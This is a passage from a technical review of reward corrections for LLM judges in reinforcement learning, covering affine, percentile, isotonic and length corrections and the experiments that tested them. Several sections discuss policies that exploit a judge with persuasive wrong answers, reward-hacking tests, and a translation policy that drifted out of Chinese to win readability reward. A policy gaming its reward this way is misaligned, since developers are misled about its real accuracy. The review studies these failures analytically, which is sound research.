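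This matters because successful training makes the policy stronger. Its remaining mistakes may become harder to spot even if it never learns to exploit the judge, so Case A may also involve some of Case B. The evidence is indirect, since these studies compared different models rather than successive versions of one policy. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs.

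Sensitivity can also drift when a policy's correct answers shift toward harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognize correct answers less reliably on hard problems, and Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest. Suppose 10% of a policy's correct answers are to the hardest problems and the rest are to the easiest. The judge's overall sensitivity is then about 0.95. If training raises the share from the hardest problems to 30%, sensitivity falls to about 0.85, even though the judge's rejection rate on each type of problem hasn't changed.

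Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or prompt type could break their assumption. They propose estimating separate error rates for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, and combining the corrected results. Grouping prompts by difficulty would handle the drift in the last example, but not a persuasive style absent from the anchors, because no group would contain it. Using more groups also leaves fewer labels for estimating each error rate.

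A team can check the assumption by labelling some of the new policy's answers, but Fiedler points out that this gives up part of the saving that made reusable error rates attractive.

### A corrected average is not a reward

The Rogan-Gladen formula estimates the accuracy of a whole set of answers, but it can also be applied to one verdict at a time, with acceptance counted as 1 and rejection as 0. In the example, every accepted answer gets (1 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 1.17 and every rejected one gets −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5. On average, correct answers get 1 and wrong ones get 0, the same scores a perfect judge would give them.

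But a wrong answer that the judge accepted still gets 1.17, the same as a correct one. Gupta and Joshi write the expected verdict as a constant plus J times the true reward, provided that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Such errors shift and shrink the average reward. The correction undoes both effects, but it adds no information about which accepted answers are wrong.

Developers could instead put the estimated accuracy into Bayes' rule and recompute the calibration map. In Case A this gives 0.92 for accepted answers and 0.36 for rejected ones, and both values are correct. In Case B it gives 0.97 for accepted answers, but only 53% of them are correct. Afrin and Shihab's mixed results came from a method of this kind. Even when the recomputed map is right, it has only two values, one for each verdict.

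### Scoring against a fixed base policy

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give up on matching a reference label. Their reward is the answer's percentile among the base policy's answers to the same prompt:

percentile = P(base answer scores lower) + ½ × P(base answer scores the same)

Before training, the method draws 100 answers per prompt from the base policy, scores them and stores the scores. A new answer's reward is the fraction of the 100 that it outscores, counting each tie as half a win. If it outscores 83 and ties with 4, its reward is 0.85.

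The formula uses only comparisons between scores, so any strictly increasing function of the score leaves the percentile unchanged. Affine corrections and Platt scaling with a positive multiplier therefore do not change it, even if they are out of date. Isotonic regression can change the percentile by creating ties, and probability weighting can change it by breaking them.

If no two answers tie, the percentiles of the base policy's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, since 30% of the answers fall below the 30th percentile, and likewise for every other percentage. Every prompt therefore starts with a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29, whether the judge is lenient or strict on that prompt. The stored mean and standard deviation described earlier cannot equalize prompts this way because they pool all prompts together.

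Equal spread is a drawback when all base answers to a prompt are equally good and the judge's scores differ only by noise, because the percentile still stretches that noise across the whole range from 0 to 1.

Ties also prevent the percentiles from being evenly spread. If a judge gives 60% of base answers a 4 and the other 40% a 5, those grades become percentiles of 0.3 and 0.8. The mean is still 0.5, but even an answer with the top grade gets only 0.8.

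The percentile is the right reward for a policy that should beat the base policy as often as possible. The win rate is the probability that a random answer from the policy outscores a random answer from the base policy, with ties counting as half. For one particular answer, that probability is its percentile. Averaging over the policy's answers gives

win rate of π over π₀ = E[percentile of y], with y drawn from π

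Maximizing the expected percentile minus the KL penalty is therefore the same as maximizing the win rate minus the KL penalty. The stored base answers do not become outdated, because the goal is still to beat the base policy. As long as the judge and the prompts stay the same, the correction stays valid however the policy changes, in the sense that a reward of 0.9 means the same thing at the end of training as at the start.

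### The experiments with percentile rewards

Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM-2 S models to be helpful, to be harmless and to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO with KL coefficients from 0.01 to 0.09. A reward model supplied the scores. The final win rates came from a larger model, PaLM-2 M, whose judgments matched human preferences 76% to 78% of the time.

At a given KL divergence from the base policy, the percentile reward had a higher win rate than several existing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness. It matched the best of them on summarization. The final judge was a different model from the one that scored outputs in training, so the gains were not confined to the training scores. However, both models had learned from the same preference datasets and may share some biases.

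The method also achieved a win rate similar to that of a restricted version of GRPO, which drew 100 answers per prompt from the fixed base policy and ran for only two epochs. The result supports storing scores in advance, but it does not show that old scores would match fresh ones over a long run in which the policy moves far from its base.

The researchers argue in an appendix that the percentile step makes reward hacking less likely. They added "Sure" to the start of preferred answers in the helpfulness training data, and a refusal phrase to preferred answers in the harmlessness data. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase was on the worse answer. The calibrated models kept higher accuracy than the uncalibrated ones.

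The percentile itself is unlikely to explain that result. Converting scores to exact percentiles cannot reverse the order of two answers to the same prompt, so if the worse answer has the higher original score, the better one cannot have the higher percentile. The paper mentions training both calibrated and uncalibrated reward models, and the difference may come from that training. The test also involved no policy, so it does not show what a policy would learn from either reward.

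*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) offers separate evidence that percentile rewards are useful. Its method trains on answers collected in advance and needs only 1 to 20 base answers per prompt. On LeetCode programming problems, it raised the share of test cases that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed from 20.9% to 32.7%. Direct preference optimization, a common method that learns from pairs of answers, reached 30.2%. The two methods also differ in how they update the policy, so the gain is not due to the percentile alone.

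### A high percentile can still be a wrong answer

*InfAlign* calls its percentile a calibrated reward, but it doesn't use "calibrated" to mean agreement with reference labels. It defines a reward model as calibrated if the model's score for an answer equals the answer's percentile among base answers. The researchers tested this on 10 prompts with 100 answers each and found large deviations on most prompts. A judge could fail that test and still predict human ratings perfectly. If every base answer to an easy question is correct, an accurate judge scores them all near 1, whereas their percentiles average 0.5. On a question that the base policy always gets wrong, the best wrong answer has a percentile close to 1.

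The percentile also does not protect against a judge whose errors change. In the earlier example, treated as a single prompt, the judge accepts 60% of base answers. An accepted answer then has a percentile of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and a rejected one has 0.2. The mean reward rises from 0.50 to 0.59 in Case A and to 0.63 in Case B. These are the correct win rates according to the judge, but the gain is larger in Case B, where the policy's accuracy did not improve.

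### How 100 base answers run out of resolution

Even if the judge ranks answers perfectly, a successful policy eventually produces answers that outscore all 100 stored answers. These all get a reward of 1, so an even better answer gets no additional reward.

How soon this happens depends on the KL coefficient β. Let u be an answer's exact percentile. Base answers are spread evenly over u, so the earlier formula for the best KL-penalized policy gives the density

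f(u) = exp(u / β) / [β(exp(1 / β) − 1)]

Matrenok and colleagues derive the denominator, which makes the total probability equal to 1. The distance from the top is g = 1 − u. For small β, the density of g is close to (1/β) exp(−g/β), so the average distance is about β. With β = 0.01, a typical answer is in the top 1% of what the base policy would write.

An answer at distance g outscores one random base answer with probability 1 − g, and outscores K of them with probability (1 − g)ᴷ, which is roughly exp(−Kg). Averaging over the policy's answers gives

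share that beats all K ≈ ∫ (1/β) exp(−g/β) exp(−Kg) dg = 1 / (1 + Kβ)

With K = 100 and β = 0.01, about half of the policy's answers beat all 100 base answers and tie at a reward of 1. With β = 0.05, about one sixth do. Both values of β are within the range that Balashankar and colleagues used.

We can also reach these numbers another way. Matrenok and colleagues note that the optimal policy behaves approximately like picking the best of 1/β + 1 base answers, or the best of 101 for β = 0.01. If we add the 100 stored answers, the best of all 201 is equally likely to be any of them, so it comes from the policy's 101 with probability 101/201, or about one half. For β = 0.05, the probability is 21/121, or about 0.17.

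These shares are averages over prompts. The share varies by prompt because the stored sample sometimes includes an exceptional answer that the policy rarely beats. With β = 0.01, the share of tied answers is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across prompts. In about one in nine groups of eight, all the answers would tie at 1, which would give GRPO no learning signal. With β = 0.05, fewer than one in a thousand groups would tie this way.

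The problem appears late in training. A policy at the optimum wins about 99% of comparisons with the base policy when β = 0.01, and about 95% when β = 0.05. At a win rate of 80%, only about 5% of answers would beat all 100 stored answers. Teams that stop early or use a strong penalty may never notice the limit. It would appear sooner with a judge that has only a few grades, since every answer with the top grade gets the same percentile from the start.

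More base answers would help, but keeping ties to 10% takes about 9/β of them per prompt, which is 180 for β = 0.05 and 900 for β = 0.01. Matrenok and colleagues found that extra base answers improved results when the training answers came from the base policy. When the training answers came from a stronger model, most of their scores lay in the upper tail, where there were few base answers to compare them with, and one to three base answers per prompt worked nearly as well as more. A coarse percentile therefore does not always ruin training. But the stronger model had already supplied good answers to learn from, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning has to use the reward to find them.

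Taking the comparison answers from a later version of the policy would restore the resolution. But a reward of 0.9 would then mean outscoring 90% of that version's answers, so the policy would no longer be maximizing its win rate against the original base.

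## The view that only relative scores matter, and which corrections change the update

The percentile reward uses only the order of a judge's scores. Ordinary GRPO uses more than the order, but it still discards part of every correction because it subtracts the group's mean reward and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. Proponents of the third view conclude that most corrections barely affect training, so it hardly matters whether they are out of date. In Case B, for instance, the fixed map overestimates the policy's accuracy by 0.16, but GRPO makes the same update as it would with an accurate map.

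The conclusion follows from a few lines of algebra for affine corrections. It fails for some other corrections, and it can fail even for affine ones when the objective contains more than a single reward.

### Why an affine correction cancels

Take a group of answers to one prompt, with rewards rᵢ, mean m and standard deviation s. An affine correction replaces each reward with

r′ᵢ = a × rᵢ + c, where a > 0

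The mean becomes a × m + c and the standard deviation becomes a × s. The new advantage is therefore

A′ᵢ = (a × rᵢ + c − a × m − c) / (a × s) = (rᵢ − m) / s = Aᵢ

Both constants cancel, whatever their values, so outdated constants give the same update as fresh ones. The constants can also differ from prompt to prompt, because the calculation involves only one group at a time.

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so c cancels but a remains, and A′ᵢ = a × Aᵢ. The policy gradient averages the advantages times ∇ log π(y | x). If all prompts share the same a, then

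corrected gradient = a × original gradient

The update keeps the same direction, and its length is multiplied by *a*. Matching the human standard deviation in the earlier example multiplies scores by 1.25, which affects a plain gradient step the same way as raising the learning rate by 25%. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which removes most of the effect of a constant factor.

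There is one small practical exception, because implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0001. If a correction divides all scores by 100, a group's standard deviation of 0.01 also falls to 0.0001, and the advantages shrink to about half their size.

*SetGRPO* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) checks the cancellation in a working pipeline. It freezes groups of answers and a copy of the policy, applies four affine corrections, and compares the updates before and after. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was at least 0.9995. One of the four corrections, a = 1 and c = 0, changes nothing, so only three tested the cancellation. Exact arithmetic would give 1 in every case, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code follows the algebra.

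### Accept-or-reject judges

Suppose a judge outputs 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. A correction gives accepted answers some value u and rejected ones a lower value v. We can write any such correction as

f(x) = v + (u − v) × x

This is affine, so it cancels too. The function may be curved elsewhere, but the judge only ever uses two points on it.

In the running example, the old calibration map gives accepted answers 0.75 and rejected ones 0.125. An up-to-date map would give 0.92 and 0.36 in Case A, and 0.53 and 0.33 in Case B. If the judge accepts three answers in a group of eight, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of 1.29 and each rejected answer −0.77 under all three maps.

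The cancellation also removes a useful effect of updating the map. In Case B, the up-to-date map puts the two verdicts only 0.20 apart because an accepted answer is not much more likely to be correct than a rejected one. Without GRPO's division, this smaller gap would shrink the reward gradient to about a third of its size under the old map, so the policy would learn less from less informative verdicts. The division restores the gradient to full size, so the policy learns as strongly from a poor judge's verdicts as from a good one's.

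### The balance with the KL penalty

Scale matters again when another term in the objective keeps its old scale. With a corrected reward, the KL-penalized objective becomes

E[a × r + c] − β × KL = a × (E[r] − (β / a) × KL) + c

Training on the corrected reward with coefficient β therefore has the same optimum as training on the raw reward with coefficient β / a. If a = 1.25, a coefficient of 0.5 acts like 0.4. At the optimum, a one-point lead in raw score multiplies an answer's relative probability by 12.2 instead of 7.4.

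GRPO's division changes this calculation. In the version that Ichihara and colleagues use, the KL penalty is a separate term that the algorithm subtracts after computing the advantages. The factor a cancels in the advantages, so the correction no longer affects the balance, but the spread of the rewards does. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show for right-or-wrong rewards that GRPO's gradient for a prompt is the ordinary gradient divided by that prompt's reward standard deviation. The same derivation works for other rewards, and adding the penalty gives

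∇E[r] / s − β × ∇KL = (1 / s) × (∇E[r] − β × s × ∇KL)

The penalty has a coefficient of β × s relative to the raw reward. If the judge's scores for a prompt bunch together and s halves, the penalty counts for half as much. With stored constants and no division, a shrinking spread instead made the penalty count for more.

Other recipes subtract the penalty from each answer's reward before they normalize. Let kᵢ be log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) for answer i. Normalizing a × rᵢ − β × kᵢ gives the same advantages as normalizing rᵢ − (β / a) × kᵢ, so the scale of the correction, a, matters here even with the division.

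An outdated value of a does little harm by itself, because it stays constant and developers who tune β with the correction in place have already allowed for it. Refitting the correction during training is riskier, because it changes β / a while the configuration file still shows the same β.

### Separate scales for separate prompts

Some corrections scale each prompt differently, for example by dividing by a standard deviation stored for that prompt. With GRPO's own division, these scales cancel. Without it, they act as weights:

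batch gradient = average over prompts of (scale of the prompt × gradient of the prompt)

Different scales across prompts change the direction of the average gradient, even though each prompt's own gradient keeps its direction. Suppose two prompts have gradients that are at right angles and equally long when their scales are equal. The average then lies at 45 degrees to both. If the second prompt's scale is five times larger, the average lies 79 degrees from the first gradient and 11 degrees from the second, so the policy learns mainly from the second prompt.

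Scales stored from the base policy can go badly out of date. Suppose the base policy fails almost every time on a hard prompt, so the stored standard deviation for that prompt is only 0.05. Later the policy starts to succeed on some attempts, and the standard deviation of its raw scores rises to 0.5. Dividing by the stored value then gives normalized rewards with a standard deviation of 10, compared with 1 for prompts whose spread has not changed, so a few such prompts could dominate a batch.

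Dividing by s, as GRPO does, avoids stale weights but also weights each prompt by 1 / s. For right-or-wrong rewards, s is 0.5 when half of the policy's attempts at a prompt are correct and about 0.1 when 99% are. The easier prompt's gradient therefore gets five times as much weight, although it is usually small before weighting.

Ge and colleagues compared these weightings on two math datasets, GSM8K and MATH. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation worked better than not dividing or dividing by one global value. The gains appeared in the middle of training, when the spread of rewards differed most between prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three schemes were statistically indistinguishable. These experiments used answer keys instead of judges, but they suggest that prompt weights matter only moderately unless some are extreme.

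### Curved maps can flip an advantage

Platt scaling, isotonic regression and quantile matching usually change the spacing between scores. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.567, so the middle answer is above average and training makes it more probable. Squaring the rewards gives 0.04, 0.36 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.403. The order is the same, but the middle answer is now below average and training makes it less probable.

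These are the advantages after GRPO's division:

| Correction | Lowest answer | Middle answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or any affine correction | −1.28 | 0.12 | 1.16 |
| Squaring | −1.15 | −0.14 | 1.29 |
| Platt scaling with a = 1, b = −0.5 | −1.21 | −0.03 | 1.24 |
| Isotonic map that ties the top two | −1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A strictly increasing correction cannot move the highest-scoring answer in a group below the mean or the lowest above it, so only the advantages of answers in between can change sign. In a group of two, every such correction gives advantages of 1 and −1. A gently curved correction changes the sign only for answers near the mean, whose advantages are already small.

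Whether a flip is right depends on the true share of correct answers at each score. The Platt map in the table converts the three scores to 0.13, 0.48 and 0.85. If those are the true shares, the middle answer is slightly worse than average and the flip is right. If training has since raised the shares to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the middle answer is better than average, and the outdated map discourages an answer that the policy should repeat.

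Defenders of the view can reply that a strictly increasing map of the rewards leaves the final policy unchanged if there is one prompt, no KL penalty and unlimited training. The best policy then always gives the highest-scoring answer, and the map doesn't change which answer that is. With a KL penalty, however, the spacing of the rewards affects the final policy. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the probability of the 0.9 answer relative to the 0.6 answer by about 20 for the raw rewards and about 90 for their squares.

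Developers can make training ignore the spacing between scores. *GOPO* (2026) sets advantages by rank alone, evenly spaced from 2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. A strictly increasing correction to the scores therefore has no effect, but a tiny difference in score counts as much as a large one. The average squared advantage also rises from 1 in GRPO to 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)) for a group of G answers, or 1.71 for eight answers. The paper derives a higher gradient variance from this increase.

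Another option is to apply the curve after subtracting the mean. *Smooth Operator* (2026) multiplies each GRPO advantage by a power of the reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the multiplier is never negative and cannot flip an advantage's sign. With a power of 2, the three advantages become −0.05, 0.04 and 0.94. The middle answer's advantage stays positive, but the update now barely discourages the worst answer.

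### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

A curved map can also slow training even when it ranks every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that, when the algorithm doesn't rescale rewards, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower limit that grows as rewards vary less among the policy's answers to the same prompt. The limit is proportional to the variance of those rewards raised to the power −1/3, so an eightfold fall in variance doubles it.

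The researchers tested this on the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia. They treated a strong reward model's scores as the true reward and made a compressed version that ranked every pair of answers the same way but with smaller gaps between scores. Five other reward models correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the initial policy's answers. They put all rewards on the same overall scale, which would have undone an affine compression, so the remaining difference came from the compression's nonlinear shape.

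The compressed reward had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.256 for the true reward and 0.314 to 0.630 for the five less accurate models. Training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the initial policy's answers, though the comparison covers only a handful of rewards. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could fall.

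This counts against the idea that only the order of scores matters, but not against the narrower claim about affine corrections. The algorithm was RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would undo a uniform shrinking of the spread within a group but not a change in the scores' relative spacing.

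The paper also proves that the same reward can separate one policy's answers well but another's poorly. A fixed curve may therefore suit the base policy but compress the trained policy's scores.

### Flat stretches of an isotonic map

A correction compresses the difference between two scores most severely when it makes them equal. In the earlier example, isotonic regression changed judge scores of 3, 4 and 5 to 2.8, 3.5 and 3.5. A group with raw scores of 3, 4, 5 and 5 has a mean of 4.25, so the answer that scored 4 is below average. After the correction, it ties with the two best answers and gets the same positive advantage. If a group contains only 4s and 5s, all its corrected rewards are 3.5, and it contributes nothing to the gradient.

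The tie may be justified, because the anchors scored 5 had slightly lower human ratings than those scored 4. But if the trained policy's 5s have become better than its 4s, the old map still assigns them the same value. The map is also flat above the highest anchor score, so more groups may tie as training raises the scores.

Adding a small multiple of the raw score to the isotonic map's output would break the ties. But if a group's scores all lie on one flat stretch, this makes the correction affine, so GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would restore the raw advantages in full and the map would have no effect. Without the division, the score differences would stay small.

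### A wrong order survives every monotone map

Suppose the answer scored 0.9 is wrong but persuasive, and the one scored 0.6 is correct. For any map f that never decreases,

f(0.9) ≥ f(0.6)

The wrong answer therefore gets at least as large an advantage as the correct one. A monotone correction can at best tie them, as in the last row of the table. Even if fresh labels show that answers scored 0.9 are usually wrong, isotonic regression cannot place them below answers scored 0.6. Platt scaling could do so only with a negative multiplier, which would reverse the order of all scores.

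So when a policy learns to exploit the judge, recalibration may improve the team's estimate of how often the policy is right, but within each group the update still favors whatever the judge scores highest.

The order can also change from one scoring to the next. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues had the same judge score the same answers twice and compared the two resulting updates for each group. The updates opposed each other (had a negative inner product) in 3.5% of the groups that *SetGRPO* accepts for training and in 11.8% of those it rejects. If *SetGRPO* accepts about 70% of groups, as in the paper's ablation study, about 6% of all groups had opposing updates.

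That comparison held the policy and the correction fixed, so the reversals came only from randomness in the judge. The affine corrections had barely changed the direction of the updates. A team using GRPO with division by the standard deviation may therefore gain more from scoring each answer several times than from refitting an affine map.

### Probability weighting uses more than the grade

Probability weighting can reorder answers because it uses information that the final grade omits. It breaks the tie between the two earlier summaries, which both had a most likely grade of 4 but averaged 4.1 and 3.7. It can also reverse the order of two answers. Suppose the judge gives the first answer grade 4 with probability 0.45, grade 3 with 0.15 and grade 2 with 0.40, and gives the second grade 5 with probability 0.05, grade 4 with 0.40 and grade 3 with 0.55. The first answer has the higher most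 likely grade (4 versus 3), but the second has the higher average (3.50 versus 3.05).

This method has no fitted constants to go out of date, but the judge's probabilities may become less reliable on new kinds of answers. GRPO can then amplify the noise, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of two, averages of 4.99 and 4.97 give advantages of 1 and −1, just as 4.1 and 3.7 do. The update therefore stays large when scores crowd near the top grade, even if the remaining difference doesn't reflect quality.

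Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used probability-weighted grades to train Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with GRPO. Two judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, graded each answer against a list of criteria. For each judge, the researchers computed the average grade E and the variance of the grade distribution, and combined the averages with the weights

weight = 1 / (1 + variance)

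A judge that is certain of one grade has a weight of 1, and an uncertain judge has less. Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, and the other's grades average 2 with a variance of 1, which gives it a weight of 0.5. The combined grade is (4 + 0.5 × 2) / 1.5 = 3.33, while a plain average would be 3. Another answer that both judges grade 3.2 would win under plain averaging but lose under this rule.

The researchers also tried ignoring answers on which the judges disagreed by more than 30% of the scale. They replaced such an answer's reward with the mean of the others in its group, which makes its advantage zero. These are the scores on the English part of HealthBench, a medical benchmark that GPT-4o mini graded:

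| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.257 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.339 |
| Both judges, probability-weighted | 0.330 |
| Both judges, whole-number grades, disagreements ignored | 0.295 |
| Both judges, probability-weighted, disagreements ignored | 0.364 |

The gap between 0.295 and 0.364 suggests that the finer grades help, but the comparison doesn't isolate probability weighting, because the better method also weights the judges by confidence and the standard whole-number setup uses ten grades instead of five. On its own, the combined method did slightly worse than either judge.

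The weights made a large difference in another comparison, on a 1,000-prompt subset. The method scored 0.336 with weights based on variance and 0.214 with weights based on the probability of the most likely grade, compared with 0.266 for the untrained model. The reported confidence intervals account for variation across test prompts but not across training runs, so some of these gaps may be due to chance in training. Liu and colleagues did repeat training five times for science questions, where the full method's score of 0.412 was not statistically significantly different from the best single judge's 0.406.

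### Corrections for length

A correction for length also uses information other than the score. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) treats a reward as the sum of the answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. The method fits a smooth trend of reward against length over a large set of answers, then subtracts that trend from the rewards.

Suppose the trend rises by 0.1 points per 100 characters. A 900-character summary with a score of 4.1 loses 0.9 points, and a 300-character summary with a score of 3.7 loses 0.3. The corrected scores are 3.2 and 3.4, so the shorter summary now scores higher. Lee and colleagues proposed separate error rates for short and long answers, which could also reorder answers if developers used them to correct individual rewards.

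An outdated trend can do more damage than an outdated affine map. If the judge's real bonus has fallen to 0.04 points per 100 characters, the right corrected scores are 3.74 and 3.58, and the longer summary should rank higher. Correcting with the old trend reverses that order. GRPO doesn't cancel the error, because the error varies with answer length. If all answers in a group were equally long, the error would be constant and would cancel.

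On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the correction raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. The change for individual models ranged from −1.02 to +9.22. A simple penalty of 0.001 points per character achieved most of the improvement, raising the average by 2.18 points. The correction assumes that longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones, so where they are better, it removes reward they should have received.

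Huang and colleagues also used corrected rewards to choose preferred answers for direct preference optimization. Length-controlled win rates improved in all four combinations of language model and reward model. But the researchers fitted the trend on the same answers that it corrected and chose the preferred answers before training began, so they never applied the trend to answers from a changed policy.

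### Several rewards added together

Many recipes add rewards for different qualities. Even an affine correction can then reverse a preference if it applies to only one of them. Ichihara and colleagues prove this for GRPO with and without the division. Suppose the first reward R₁ prefers answer a, the second reward R₂ prefers answer b, and their sum prefers a. If corrections multiply R₁ by a₁ and R₂ by a₂, the preference reverses when

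a₂ / a₁ > (R₁(a) − R₁(b)) / (R₂(b) − R₂(a))

For example, suppose one judge scores quality, another scores brevity, and the two scores are added. Answer a gets 4.1 for quality and 3.0 for brevity, and answer b gets 3.7 and 3.3, so answer a wins by 7.1 to 7.0. If a correction multiplies only the brevity scores, answer b wins once the multiplier exceeds 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33. With a multiplier of 1.5, answer b wins by 8.65 to 8.60. Multiplying both judges' scores by the same positive number, or adding a constant to either judge's scores, would not change which answer wins.

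When rewards are added, the one with the larger spread has more influence on the sum. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the GRPO advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. *MO-GRPO* normalizes each reward within the group before adding them, so both correlations become 0.71. The proof that affine corrections cancel then applies to each reward separately. But a reward that hardly distinguishes between the answers also gets as much influence as one that does.

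The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into Chinese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability, both from automatic metrics rather than LLM judges. Before training, 14.7% of the outputs were not in Chinese. Ordinary GRPO raised this share to 68.7%, because the policy learned to produce other text that earned better readability scores. The share was 70.7% without the division and 5.6% with *MO-GRPO*.

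They also tested a fixed correction for translation into Japanese, using a mean and standard deviation for each reward that they estimated on older data and kept constant throughout training. Neither reward dominated, and the result was only slightly worse than with normalization within each group. In this experiment, putting the rewards on a reasonable scale mattered more than keeping that scale up to date.

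Ichihara and colleagues nevertheless warn that fixed constants may not suit every kind of text. In their Japanese data, the standard deviation of Llama's readability scores was 2.4 times that of its accuracy scores on social media posts and 3.4 times on speech. If the algorithm subtracts the group mean, outdated means cancel, but an outdated ratio between the standard deviations still gives one reward too much influence. Training could also change the ratio, for instance if only one judge's scores cluster near the top of the scale.

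### An analogy from running times

A reward based on running times instead of judge scores shows another way outdated constants can be harmless. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reward a program for being correct and for being fast compared with stored running times of human solutions. The stored times go out of date when server speed changes, so an affine correction converts them to current conditions.

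The proof for affine corrections doesn't cover this case, because the correction changes the reference times, not the reward. But in the most successful setup, a correct program's reward depends on how it ranks among the human solutions, and small errors in the constants often leave that rank unchanged. If those solutions take 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 seconds, a program that takes 0.15 seconds ranks second, even if an error makes all the reference times 20% too long. An error changes the rank only when it moves a reference time past the program's own. In repeated runs of the same programs, individual running times varied by about 9%, but a program's average percentile among the human solutions varied by only about 2 points.

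A rank-based reward can therefore tolerate somewhat inaccurate constants, even though they do not cancel exactly. An error in the reference times affects all programs for a problem through the same few numbers. But a judge that overrates one style of answer makes errors that differ between answers in the same group, and neither ranking nor normalization removes them.

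## Whether calibration holds on the answers a policy produces during training

Testing whether a fixed correction stays calibrated requires reference labels for answers from every stage of training. Human ratings on that scale are expensive, but for mathematics problems a program can check each answer against a key and label it correct or incorrect at almost no cost. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this for whole training runs, which they say no earlier work had done. They did not give the judge the key.

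### The judge and its two parameters

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. At each of 100 steps, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems from the MATH training set, or 25,600 answers per run. The judge, FxAI-DM, is a language model of about 27 billion parameters. Instead of writing text, it uses an added readout head to turn its internal state into a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. Here the question was whether the final answer was correct. Judges often favor an option because of its position, so the researchers asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the two probabilities.

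They then applied the fixed Platt scaling described earlier. Its 1,024 anchors came from Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and 36% of them were correct. The fit gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, so the correction mostly subtracts a constant from the log-odds. It lowers a raw probability of 0.90 to 0.85 and one of 0.50 to 0.36.

The main control was a softmax judge, which takes its probability from the ordinary next-token probabilities of the option letters. It used the same underlying language model, prompt, averaging and anchors, and differed only in the readout. Its fit gave a = 0.718 and b = −0.799, which lowers 0.90 to 0.69 and 0.50 to 0.31.

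Of two further runs, one used the answer key as the reward and the other used a coin flip. The coin-flip run is a useful comparison because Qwen models sometimes improve at mathematics even with random rewards.

### Calibration over 100 training steps

These are the measurements on each run's own answers:

| | FxAI-DM | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
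| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Mean reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The last row shows the mean residual from the audit in *Causal Judge Evaluation* with its sign reversed, and the range covers the whole run. FxAI-DM's gap stayed almost constant, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

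This is the best direct evidence that a fixed correction can last. During the run, the policy's average answer on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems, grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. But most of the change that the correction had to handle probably came before the first step, in the move from the four anchor models to Qwen. The experiment is therefore a harder test of transfer between models than of a long run of optimization against the judge.

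Both judges were also somewhat worse calibrated on-policy than on the anchors. The fitted FxAI-DM's ECE rose by about half from 0.048 on the anchors, and the fitted softmax judge's more than doubled from 0.062. A team that compared the two judges only on the anchors would have seen a small difference and might have picked either.

The comparison is limited because each judge's figures come from the run it rewarded, so the two sets of answers differ. The policy trained with the softmax judge still wrote answers of about 856 tokens at the end. The ECE also pools all 100 steps, so only the gap in the last row shows how calibration changed over time.

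### Both judges undervalued the policy

The sign of the gap matches Case A, in which the policy is correct more often than the anchors were. Only 36% of the anchors were correct, whereas the untrained policy solved 69% of the training problems in at least four of eight attempts. The negative b partly reflects the anchors' low success rate, so it makes the judge's scores too low for a better policy.

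This undervaluation explains much of the remaining error. The ECE cannot be smaller than the absolute gap, so a gap of about 0.05 accounts for at least two thirds of FxAI-DM's ECE of 0.074, and a gap of about 0.11 accounts for more than three quarters of the softmax judge's 0.141. Both judges might have looked better calibrated if the anchors had included more correct answers.

### The failure on hard problems

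By the same reasoning, the judge should overvalue a policy that is correct less often than the anchors, and Agnihotri and Kapoor found this in a second experiment. They selected the 1,758 training problems on which the base policy got at most three of eight attempts right, and trained on those alone for 50 steps with the same two Platt parameters. The mean corrected probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

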